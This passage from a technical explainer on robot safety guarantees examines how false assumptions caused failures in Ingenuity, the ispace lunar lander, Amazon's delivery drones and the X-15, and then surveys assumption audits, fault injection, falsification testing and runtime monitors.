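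The team found that faults like these could stop the idealised algorithm completely. They solved this by having the robots monitor one another. If a robot is stuck or has been pushed, its distances to its neighbours change in ways that don't match its intended movement. A stuck robot can then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it, and a pushed robot can recalculate its position.

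With this addition, the full swarm formed two different shapes in about 12 hours each. The team also ran 11 trials with smaller groups, including ten in which about 100 robots formed the same rectangle. All 13 trials produced the complete shape without anyone helping the robots. The shapes were slightly warped because errors in the robots' positions accumulated as each shape grew. Slow robots also caused traffic jams, which the idealised models had not predicted.

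The guarantee that a shape would form therefore held in every reported trial, but the robots ran the proven algorithm with fault handling that the idealised model had not needed. *Technical Problems With "Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm"* (2017) objects that the system is only partly self-assembling, because a person has to place the seeds and only the robots at the edge take part at any time. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with living systems, but it doesn't count against the theorem, which assumes the seeds are already in place.

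## Accidents and anomalies in deployed robots

The Kilobot team chose the robots, the floor and the task, and could watch every failure. Robots in service may run for years in places their designers never considered. Engineers or official investigators have published enough detail about a few of their failures to show which assumption was false. None of the accounts below mentions a formal proof that the robot would behave correctly. The designers relied on calculated margins, simulations and earlier successes. In most of these cases, the assumption suited the original plan and became false when someone changed the terrain, the landing site, the software or the equipment on board.

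### Wrong timestamps on Mars

NASA's Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than 2 kg, flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Its estimator added up readings from an inertial sensor to track the helicopter's position, velocity and tilt, and the controller acted on the result 500 times a second. Errors accumulate in such a sum, so a camera photographed the ground 30 times a second to correct it. The estimator handled each picture in three steps:

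1. Read the timestamp to find out when the camera took the picture.
2. Predict where features from earlier pictures, such as rocks and sand ripples, should appear at that moment.
3. Compare the prediction with the picture and use the difference to correct the estimates.

The timestamp allows the estimator to compensate for the delay between taking a picture and processing it, but only if the timestamp is right.

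About 54 seconds into the Ingenuity Mars helicopter's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, its navigation system lost a single picture. That alone would hardly have mattered, but every later picture then arrived with the wrong timestamp. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, explains in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* that the estimator kept correcting "phantom errors". The helicopter began to roll and pitch back and forth by more than 20°.

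Grip gives no figure for the timing error, but even one frame, 33 milliseconds, would have had a noticeable effect. A helicopter tilting at 20° per second turns by two-thirds of a degree in that time. At a height of 10 m, this moves the centre of the picture by about 12 cm on the ground. The estimator would treat the shift as an error in its estimates, and the controller would respond to a movement that had not happened. Each response would tilt the helicopter again and produce another false correction.

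According to NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021), the team suspected that processing 13-megapixel images from the helicopter's colour camera may have overloaded the computer, which then occasionally dropped a navigation picture. An engineer could not have found this problem in the estimator's equations, because the colour camera does not appear in them. The team took no colour images on the next two flights and prepared an update that added a simple runtime monitor to detect and correct mismatched timestamps.

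Ingenuity still landed safely, about 5 m from its target. Grip credits the stability margin, which the engineers had designed to tolerate large errors, including timing errors. Earlier flights had never needed the full margin. The software also ignored the camera during the last part of every descent, so the rocking stopped just before touchdown. The engineers had adopted that rule to keep the motion estimates smooth near the ground, without foreseeing this fault.

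### Sand with too few features

Engineers planned for Ingenuity to make up to five flights in 30 days over flat ground with plenty of pebbles. It made 72 flights and covered more than 30 times the planned distance. By the end it had reached a region of steep, smooth sand ripples, where its camera had little to track.

The problem developed over three flights. Travis Brown, the chief engineer, told SpaceNews that the navigation system began to struggle on flight 70, although still within the range of past experience. Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed it was designed for, and bounced through the sand without apparent damage. Nobody had calculated how often its structure could survive landings so far outside its design range.

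Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help controllers work out where the helicopter was. It climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer detect enough features. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

Without the camera, small errors grow quickly. If the estimated tilt is wrong by 1°, a helicopter that should be hovering accelerates sideways at about 6.5 cm/s² in Martian gravity. Over 12 seconds, this adds almost 0.8 m/s, more than the design limit of 0.5 m/s. The rule of ignoring the camera near the ground could not help this time because it works only if the estimates are still good when the camera data stops.

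According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), investigators think Ingenuity most likely hit the slope of a ripple while moving fast sideways, which tipped it so sharply that all four rotor blades snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The team had at first thought the blades struck the ground. Grip told SpaceNews that fatigue or unseen damage from flight 71 might instead have broken them just before touchdown. The evidence is therefore better for the navigation failure than for exactly how the blades broke.

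Nobody could repair Ingenuity, so the investigators made recommendations for future helicopters, which should be able to navigate over terrain with few features and handle telemetry more robustly after an anomaly. The designers knew from the start that Ingenuity's navigation needed textured terrain. This limit was reasonable for five flights, but the mission's success led to later flights over terrain with too little texture.

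### Two wrong altitudes

The Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The lander's software combined a running estimate of altitude with readings from a laser rangefinder, and it used a gate like a Kalman filter's to reject readings that differed too much from the estimate. The designers included the gate so that a faulty sensor could not disrupt the descent, in effect assuming that a large enough disagreement meant a bad sensor.

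On its way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km. The rangefinder correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude. ispace (2023) found that the software treated the reading as a fault and rejected the sensor's later readings too. At the scheduled landing time, the estimated altitude was zero, but the true altitude was about 5 km. The drop at the rim explains about 3 km of that error. The published accounts don't explain the other 2 km, which may have built up while the lander flew without the rangefinder.

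The lander had done everything else as planned. It was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, so it would have needed over 80 minutes to reach the ground, but its fuel ran out first. A fall from 5 km in lunar gravity lasts about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 127 m/s.

ispace had run many landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021. Jatan Mehta's account of the company's briefing, *Moon Monday #129*, adds that it settled on the crater only a month before the launch in December 2022. Most of the testing had been for an earlier site on a plain. The software would probably have passed any number of further tests on that plain. For its next missions, ispace promised changes to the software and a wider range of simulated terrain.

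The opposite mistake, accepting a false altitude, brought down two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones during tests in Oregon on 16 December 2024. An incorrect reading after a software installation led the drones to register a landing while they were still in the air, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) statement quoted by DroneDJ (2025). *Unmanned Airspace* reports that the drones cut their motors at more than 200 feet (about 60 m).

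Press accounts blamed lidar readings made worse by rain. This is doubtful because the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The NTSB's stated cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, includes only the wrong altitude and the recent update.

Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had left out the metal prongs that earlier models used to confirm contact with the ground. A contact switch and a lidar fail for different reasons, so a drone that needed both signals before cutting its motors would probably have kept flying. The US aviation regulator approved changes to the altitude sensing in March 2025. In Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), an Amazon spokesperson said the company had used several sensor inputs to prevent a single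 bad lidar reading from causing an accident, but declined to explain how the system works.

In these two cases, a designer can't solve the problem just by making the gate stricter or looser. A gate strict enough to reject the false reading of zero at 60 m would also reject the correct reading at the crater rim. As with the rangefinder and the open door, the readings alone aren't enough to determine whether they are correct, but a terrain map or a contact switch might be.

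### An adaptive controller at Mach 5

The X-15 was a crewed rocket plane, not a robot, but one of the three aircraft carried an early adaptive controller whose failure investigators have studied in unusual detail. The plane dropped from a bomber, climbed as high as 108 km and glided back. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in very thin air and a strong effect lower down, so no single controller gain suited the whole flight.

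Honeywell's MH-96 controller adjusted the gain during flight. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the signal to the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, which usually means a control loop is close to instability. If the oscillation grew past a preset size, the controller lowered the gain. The designers didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately, and pilots rated the system better than fixed gains during re-entry.

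Nobody had proved that it was stable. It predates the adaptive-control proofs whose conditions Rohrs and colleagues later examined. People expected it to work because of feasibility studies, a simulator and test flights.

The rule assumes that an oscillating signal means the gain is too high and that a quiet signal means it can be raised. NASA's engineers found that both assumptions could fail. Electrical noise could look like an oscillation and lower the gain, leaving the aircraft poorly damped. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the gain rose past the safe value.

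The control surfaces also had a top speed of 26° per second. If the controller commands a surface to swing 10° either way once a second, the surface needs a peak speed of about 63° per second. Limited to 26° per second, it swings only 6.5° either way and lags the command by about 0.14 seconds, or 50° of the cycle. The extra lag can sustain an oscillation that has already started. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one could leave no control over the other. On two flights the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

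On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams piloted the aircraft on its 65th flight. It carried a new experimental probe in a wingtip pod. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events, timed here from release from the bomber.

| Time (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in the probe's motor disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
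| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:33 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far; a slow drift in heading follows |
| 2:21 | He reports the loss of pitch and roll damping |
| 2:58 | He switches to direct control of the small steering rockets |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
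| 4:30 | The MH-96 drives the control surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft breaks up |

Barshi and colleagues concluded that rapid oscillation of the control surfaces produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. The accident would probably not have happened if Adams had switched off the adaptive controller when he took direct control, as he was supposed to. They also judged that he had probably read an instrument in the wrong mode while under an extremely heavy workload.

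Barshi and colleagues place much of the responsibility on managers, the aircraft's design and ground control. Managers had not required environmental testing of the probe, because they did not class it as critical to the flight. The aircraft was not designed to warn Adams that his instruments and controls might be unreliable, and ground control did not warn him either. Fifteen seconds after he reported the loss of damping, ground control told him he was looking "real good". Barshi and colleagues think the controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it once they had clear signs of trouble.

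The aircraft had made 64 flights with this controller before the accident. Even if all of them had been alike, that record would not rule out a nearly 5% chance of loss per flight. The crash ended the use of the MH-96 on the X-15, since no other X-15 had carried it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

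### Would a proof have saved the X-15?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller. They modeled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and began to spin, and the adaptive gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin, which required a piloting technique that the model did not include.

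They then replaced the MH-96 with a design that they call provably correct. It combines a set of linear quadratic controllers, each designed for one flight condition, with an adaptive law that has a stability proof. The law calculates how much of the tracking error comes from a control surface reaching its limit and adapts only to the rest, so it does not raise its gains in response to error that no gain could correct. With the same fault, the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

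The evidence from Dydek and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception". Only 65 of those flights used the MH-96, and the simulation tested one assumed fault. The proof allows for a limit on how far a control surface can move, which was 30° in the 2008 model, but the model includes no limit on how fast it can move. NASA's engineers had traced the instability largely to this speed limit, which adds lag. The proof also doesn't cover a misread instrument or a decision on the ground to continue the flight.

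The work does show that a controller designed around saturation can survive a fault that defeats a simulated MH-96. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) describe more cautiously how the controller and the aircraft "might have" combined to cause the crash. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and attributes the loss of control to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures acting together. Before applying the modern theorem to a new aircraft, an engineer would have to check that its actuators are fast enough and that its sensors keep working during an electrical fault.

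### Road vehicles and the problem of counting

Some designs, such as Ford's BlueCruise, automate part of the driving and rely on the driver to stay attentive. In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on the automation had contributed to two fatal BlueCruise crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. It asked Ford to detect distraction better and to reduce excessive speeding, and asked the government for stronger performance standards. A proof that the car stays in its lane would not have addressed the overreliance, because such a proof does not cover the driver's attention.

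Companies sometimes issue a fix before investigators have found the failed assumption. In October 2025 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Waymo recalled its cars in December. By then, officials in Texas had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

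On 12 January 2026, after the recall, Waymo was again involved when six vehicles passed a stopped school bus in Austin, without a crash. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman took the continued violations as evidence that the recall had not fully solved the problem. He expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years. Until the NTSB determines a probable cause, outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed to recognise the bus, misjudged its signals or did something else.

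Calculating a failure rate from the 19 passes requires a count of the stopped buses the cars encountered. The rate would be alarming if they encountered 200, but might be lower than that of human drivers if they encountered 200,000.

Counting accident records has other problems. One MK30 crash, described in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), happened while Amazon was testing the drone's emergency landing. The testers had put a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone overhead, so the crash is weak evidence of how often customers' deliveries go wrong. The two drones that crashed in December 2024 had the same faulty update, so their crashes should not be counted as two independent failures.

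The public record also depends on who publishes. Mehta calls ispace's briefing unusually candid, and NASA described flight 6 in detail even though the helicopter landed safely. A company whose robot recovers from a similar fault may never mention it. Accidents that a proof prevents also go unreported. When a warehouse's rules make one robot wait for another that is running late, there is no collision to investigate. Counting the collisions the rules prevent would require comparing that warehouse with a similar one that runs without them, preferably in a simulator.

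## How engineers find, test and monitor assumptions

Several of the assumptions that failed in these accidents can each be stated in one line. Ingenuity needed ground with visible texture, and ispace's lander needed terrain where the altitude never jumped by 3 km. Someone has to write such a condition down before engineers can check it ahead of a mission and monitor it during one.

### What researchers write down

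Li and colleagues counted the assumptions that researchers do write down. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand from 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance during operation). They copied out each assumption, the guarantee it supports and any stated consequences if the assumption fails. They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags and grouped the tags into four categories. For example, a limit on how late a camera's detections may arrive gets a timing tag and a perception tag. The 423 assumptions have 637 tags in total, and the percentages below are shares of those tags.

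| Category | Share of tags | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | the simplified equations are close enough to the machine |
| External constraints | 19.0% | weather, people, faults, outside tools such as a simulator |
| Physical | 18.7% | starting states, motor limits, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | noise, delay, missed objects |

The last row amounts to about 54 tags, roughly one for every two papers. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. A robot can't reliably avoid what it doesn't detect, so it is strange that perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance or feasibility guarantees.

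The 8.5% is probably too low. One broad tag, for the choice of mathematical model, accounts for 35.5% of the total, and Li and colleagues warn that some assumptions about sensing may have been counted under it. They also left out research on real-time scheduling, security and human interaction, and had a second person check only 10–20% of the coding. The ranking of the categories is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

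They ask authors to report four things:

1. The set of starting states for which the guarantee holds, and how the result changes as that set grows.
2. The limits on sensor noise, delay, lost readings and missed objects. One surveyed paper assumes that at most k of any m consecutive readings go missing, which an engineer can check from a log.
3. The measured properties of any neural network, such as how sharply its output can change with its input.
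4. The sources of randomness and the accepted level of risk for each.

For the fourth, they suggest a statement with two probabilities:

Pr_data[ Pr_run[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability concerns the robot's runs, and the outer one concerns the data used to design or calibrate it. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible data sets must lead to a robot that meets the guarantee on at least 99% of its runs. If a paper reports only a "95% guarantee", readers can't tell which probability the 95% refers to.

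### How practitioners test robots

Robotics engineers often find a false assumption by running the robot until something goes wrong. For *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) interviewed 12 practitioners and excluded two whose work didn't involve robots. Several of the others relied on frequent field tests, in one case once or twice a week. One of them had seen sensors produce strange data at −30 °C, which nobody had anticipated. Few used simulation for testing, and only one used it for automated tests. Five said simulators weren't realistic enough.

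Other developers use simulators more. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) surveyed 82 developers, of whom 85% had used simulation for testing. Of those, 60%, or about half of all respondents, had used it in automated tests. These results don't really conflict with the study by Afzal and colleagues, which made no claim about how common each practice is. The survey also recruited through online communities, where people who avoid simulators had less reason to answer. *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020), based on 18 interviews and 156 survey responses, found that real-world testing was among the most common activities, yet respondents still ranked robustness and validation as their greatest challenges.

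In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and counted 43 on simulation, 13 on real-world tests, seven on integration tests and three on unit tests. Few papers covered integration tests, even though the researchers note that robot failures often come from the interactions between components that these tests check. The counts are approximate because pairs of reviewers agreed on only half of a sample of titles and 71% of a sample of abstracts.

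Testers also need to define what counts as a pass. For example, they have to decide whether a robot that stops 5 cm from its target has failed. Some of the practitioners whom Afzal and colleagues interviewed found such decisions hard, especially for automated tests. Testers can base them on a guarantee if someone puts numbers on its assumptions and its conclusion.

### An assumption audit

An assumption audit lists everything a guarantee depends on, the evidence for each assumption, and what happens if that assumption is false. It takes five steps.

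1. List the assumptions. Start with the theorem's stated conditions, then follow the signal from the sensor through the software to the motors and note what the proof takes for granted at each point. The survey of simulators by Aljalbout and colleagues is a useful reminder of what models leave out, such as slack in joints, worn parts and battery voltage that sags under load.
2. Make each one measurable. "The sensor is accurate" becomes "the reading is within 5 cm of the true distance for every surface in the building".
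3. Attach evidence, with the date, the hardware and the software version. The panel in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) set pass/fail criteria in advance for emergency stops and obstacle detection. But over three years nobody systematically recorded the software versions, so an outsider can't tell exactly which programs passed.
4. Work out the consequence of a violation, as a number if possible.
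5. Name an owner, who will notice if the assumption stops being true and can take the robot out of service. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) addresses separate guidelines to developers and to quality-assurance teams. In a warehouse, some assumptions belong to neither group, because the site manager controls the floor and the people on it.

For example, a warehouse robot might have a top speed of 1.5 m/s and a safety filter that allows full speed only if the path is clear for 1.10 m. That distance consists of 30 cm for a reaction time of 0.2 s, 75 cm for braking at 1.5 m/s² and 5 cm for sensor error. The table gives the speed at which the robot would hit an obstacle if one assumption failed and the robot had already used up the other allowances.

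| Assumption | Evidence to collect | Example of a violation | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance readings are within 5 cm | Tape measurements on every surface, including shiny wrapping | Reading 10 cm too long: impact at 0.39 m/s | Sensor engineer |
| Braking starts within 0.2 s | Timed stops with the computer fully loaded | Reaction in 0.4 s: impact at 0.95 m/s | Software lead |
| The robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more | Brake tests with full load and low battery on each floor | Wet floor, 0.75 m/s²: impact at 1.06 m/s | Site manager |
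| Obstacles stand still | Barriers and access records | A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 m before the robot stops | Site manager |

An engineer with time for only one more test should test the brakes rather than the sensor. The assumption in the last row needs a different remedy. Allowing for a person who walks towards the robot would raise the clear distance from 1.10 m to 2.90 m, which might make the robot useless in a narrow aisle. The warehouse could instead use a gate to keep people out, but the safety guarantee would then depend on the gate.

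The table also needs an expiry date. Most of ispace's tests went out of date when the landing site changed. The owner should recheck the relevant row after any new floor coating, heavier load or software update.

### Checking an estimator's reported error

If an estimator supplies the distance to the obstacle, the engineer needs to know whether its reported variance is right. The usual test statistic is the normalised estimation error squared,

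ε = (x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂),

where x is the true state, x̂ is the estimate and P is the reported covariance. With one unknown, ε is just the squared error divided by the reported variance. If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and P is correct, ε averages 1 for one unknown and n for n unknowns. In 50 independent runs with one unknown, the average should fall between about 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of such experiments. A much higher average means that the estimator is overconfident.

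The rangefinder with a constant offset in each run fails this test badly. After 100 readings, the filter reports a variance of 0.04 cm², but the true mean squared error is 1.03 cm², so ε averages about 26.

The test requires the true distance, which a working robot doesn't have. Engineers therefore often use the innovation, the difference between a new reading and the filter's prediction of it. The squared innovation divided by its predicted variance should also average 1. But the offset is present in both the reading and the prediction, so it cancels. The remaining independent noise has a variance of 3 cm² instead of the predicted 4 cm², so the average is 0.75. An engineer who relied on the innovations would conclude that the filter slightly overestimated its errors, when they were about five times as large as it reported. Someone therefore still has to check the true distance with a tape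 measure from time to time.

### Checking the model and the delay

System identification fits a model to recordings of a robot's commands and movements. Engineers then check the residuals, the part of the movement that the model fails to predict, preferably on recordings not used for the fit. If the model has captured everything except random noise, the residuals won't be correlated with earlier commands. With 400 samples, a correlation beyond about ±0.10 at any given time lag would occur by chance 5% of the time. If the motor responds one period late but the model assumes it responds immediately, the model is wrong after every change of command, and the residuals are correlated with the commands.

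The recording has to include commands fast enough to excite the dynamics missing from the model. The Rohrs plant would pass this test with slow commands, because at 0.1 radians per second its unmodelled part shifts the signal's phase by less than 1°, which ordinary sensor noise would hide. At 16.1 radians per second, it shifts the phase by 94° and halves the signal's amplitude.

The most direct way to measure the delay is from one end of the system to the other. An engineer can drop a board in front of the warehouse robot's sensor and record, on a single clock, when the board appears and when the brakes engage. Software logs can miss part of this interval, because some programs add the timestamp only when the data reach the computer. The proof depends on a maximum delay, so the average is of little use. If the filter runs 20 times a second, a delay that affects one computation in 10,000 occurs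 about every eight minutes.

Engineers should test timing while the computer runs all its other jobs. A test of Ingenuity's computer with the colour camera off would not have revealed the suspected overload.

A hardware-in-the-loop trial can test timing before the robot moves. Engineers connect the robot's real computer to a simulated body and sensors that run in real time. Such a trial would probably have shown that the computer on Kong's racing car was too slow for contouring control. The trial can't test the brakes or the floor, because both are simulated.

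### Fault injection

Fault injection tests how software behaves when an assumption about its inputs is false. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, built a tool that intercepts messages between a robot's programs and alters them according to rules. A typical rule sets one field in one type of message to a chosen value for a set period. The values come from a list of those known to cause failures, such as infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of calculations like zero divided by zero). Other messages pass through unchanged, so the robot's feedback loops keep running.

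This lets the tool trigger faults that occur only in certain situations. One vehicle enforced its speed limit when driving forwards but not in reverse, because the program compared the limit with a negative speed. Of the 133 bugs the team could classify this way, 74 needed other messages to start the system, put it in the right mode or keep it running until the effect appeared.

The team tested 17 systems over five years and analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. One bad value in a single field was enough to trigger 42% of them. In one case, a robot's measured speed became NaN ("not a number"). Any comparison such as "is the speed above the limit?" returns false for NaN, so the program never detected excessive speed, and the robot kept accelerating.

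The warehouse robot could have the same fault. If its program brakes when the distance is less than 1.10 m, the robot keeps driving after a NaN reading. If the program instead allows full speed only when the distance is at least 1.10 m, the robot slows down after the same reading. The two rules are equivalent in a mathematical analysis because every distance there is a number.

About 69% of the bugs made a program crash or freeze, which any test can detect. But the team had no safety requirements for some of the robots, so it could find only crashes and freezes on them. On one robot with written requirements, 64% of the bugs broke a requirement without causing a crash or freeze. An audit helps because it gives the tester something to check beyond crashes and freezes.

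Hutchison and colleagues judged that 58 of the bugs could have been prevented by simple checks on single inputs, and 40 by checking that related inputs agree, such as an array's stated size and its real length. Neither kind of check would have caught the remaining 14. Most of the systems were prototypes, and the team couldn't compare its tool with other methods, so an ordinary set of tests might have caught many of the same bugs.

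### Searching for a scenario that fails

In falsification, a program searches for an input that breaks a stated requirement. It needs a score that falls as the robot gets closer to a violation, such as the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle during a run. The program changes the scenario a little, simulates it again and favours the changes that lower the score. This search finds difficult cases much faster than random testing if small changes in the scenario usually cause small changes in the score.

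In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) used this approach on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. They began with five hand-made scenarios, such as narrow corridors and cluttered spaces. The search then moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible. An experimental navigation program completed 40.3% of the resulting missions, and a newer one completed 71.2% of them.

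The search selected scenarios for their difficulty, so these percentages don't estimate how often ANYmal fails at work. The failures also include runs in which the robot stopped itself close to an obstacle or ran out of time. The comparison between the two programs favours the newer one, because the search designed the missions to make the older one fail. Correcting for this would require also running both programs on missions designed to make the newer one fail.

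ANYbotics, the company that makes the robot, then used the tool for six months on its released navigation program and four candidate replacements. In a survey, eight of its engineers reported that the tool found weaknesses that manual tests had missed. The company kept the performance figures confidential. Setting up the tool had taken one researcher three months at about 80% of his time, although the new code for the two main programs came to only about 600 lines.

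A scenario that fails in simulation proves that the simulated robot can violate the requirement, and engineers can often reproduce the failure on the real one. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. The requirement may hold, or the search may have stopped too early or been unable to vary the condition that causes a failure. For example, a search that only moves obstacles can't find failures caused by a wet floor.

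### Monitors derived from a proof

Some assumptions can be true during every test and false a month later, so the robot has to keep checking them. To derive such a check with ModelPlex, engineers first prove a statement of the form

A → [α]P,

which means that if the robot starts in a state satisfying A, every run of the model α ends in a state satisfying P. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of a safety model for self-driving cars, explains the rest. During operation, the monitor takes two measured states and checks whether the model could have produced the second from the first. If it could, and A held in the first state, the second state satisfies P.

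In the warehouse robot's model, obstacles stand still and the robot drives at up to 1.5 m/s. The distance to an obstacle can therefore shrink by at most 7.5 cm in a 0.05 s period. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s while it drives towards them at full speed, the distance shrinks by 15 cm and the monitor raises an alarm. Any other movement that the model rules out also triggers the alarm, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise people.

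That calculation assumes perfect readings. If each reading can be wrong by 5 cm in either direction, the measured change can be wrong by 10 cm. The monitor then has to allow 17.5 cm to avoid false alarms, and it may miss the person. Comparing readings three periods apart solves the problem. The model allows 22.5 cm, or 32.5 cm with the sensor error, while the approaching person produces a measured change of at least 35 cm. But the robot and the person get 45 cm closer in that time, which the clear distance has to include.

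*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes ModelPlex from Simplex, an older design in which a monitor can switch control from an unproven controller to a safer one. Both protect the robot against bad commands, but ModelPlex monitors also check the physical result against the model and come with a proof that the monitoring formula is correct.

The monitor can stop a bad command before the motors receive it, but it can detect a departure from the modelled physics only after the departure has begun. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) states that the monitor detects such a departure at the earliest possible point. In the model, the robot could still recover if the fallback took over as soon as the departure began. A real fallback takes over slightly later, so the designer has to allow for the delay.

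### Combining several monitors

Many assumptions can't be observed directly in the readings, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that they hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each one and combine the monitors' estimates. If a proof needs two assumptions to hold together and their monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest way to combine these estimates is to multiply them, which gives 0.72.

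This number is meaningful only if each monitor is calibrated. When a monitor reports 0.8, the assumption should be true about 80% of the time. The team adjusted each monitor on recorded data to improve its calibration.

Multiplying the outputs also treats the assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that this may not be conservative if the assumptions share a cause of failure. The warning applies mainly when one assumption serves as a backup for another. Suppose a robot needs only one of two sensors, and each works 90% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time, but if they always fail together because the same dust blinds both, at least one works only 90% of the time. When the proof needs both assumptions, a shared cause can make the product too cautious. If each assumption holds 90% of the time and they always fail together, both hold 90%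 of the time, but the product is 81%.

They tested the method on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks: a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In each system, one monitor estimated whether the proof worked for the starting or current state, and the other checked whether recent movements fitted the model. The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

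| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model fit only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The product did better than either monitor alone, although it was only slightly better than the state monitor for the underwater vehicle. Separate teams can develop the monitors for the product, whereas the Bayesian combination needs recordings in which both monitors ran together.

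The team then retuned the monitors to be more cautious. For the underwater vehicle, the product had been about 18 percentage points too confident in its most overconfident range, and retuning removed this. But the average gap between its confidence and the real frequency of safe outcomes rose from 11 points to 31, because its confidence was now too low in safe situations. For the car, the same retuning barely reduced the overconfidence. One of the car's monitors became more cautious on average but less so when it reported at least 90% confidence, where an error is most dangerous.

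### False alarms and backup controllers

An assumption monitor is useful to the extent that false assumptions lead to failure. In the two simulations they usually did. When the assumptions were false, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. But on the physical racing car, the verified controllers safely completed two-thirds of the runs with the shiny surfaces uncovered. If the lidar assumption failed in all of those runs, a perfect monitor would have raised an alarm in every one, including the safe ones.

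Even rare false alarms add up. A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, a single robot has one about every 14 hours, and a fleet of 100 has about seven an hour. If a real violation occurs once in 1,000 hours per robot, only about one alarm in 70 is genuine, and staff will soon learn to press reset without looking. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove most of the false ones if the errors were independent. However, it delays the response by another 0.05 s, during which a robot at full speed travels 7.5 cm, and a patch of shiny wrapping that disturbs ten readings in a row would still cause a false alarm.

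After an alarm, the monitor commonly switches the robot from its main controller, which may be a neural network, to a safer backup that is simple enough to verify. The switch has to happen while the backup can still keep the robot safe. For the warehouse robot, the backup is braking, which has to start by 1.10 m at full speed. A drone can't just turn its motors off, so its backup might be a hover or a controlled landing, and both need a working estimator.

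The audit should also cover the backup's assumptions. Braking, for example, needs a dry floor. If both controllers use the same lidar, a false reading can affect both. An error in the model can also delay the switch to the backup, as it did for the simulated quadrotor that was heavier than modeled.

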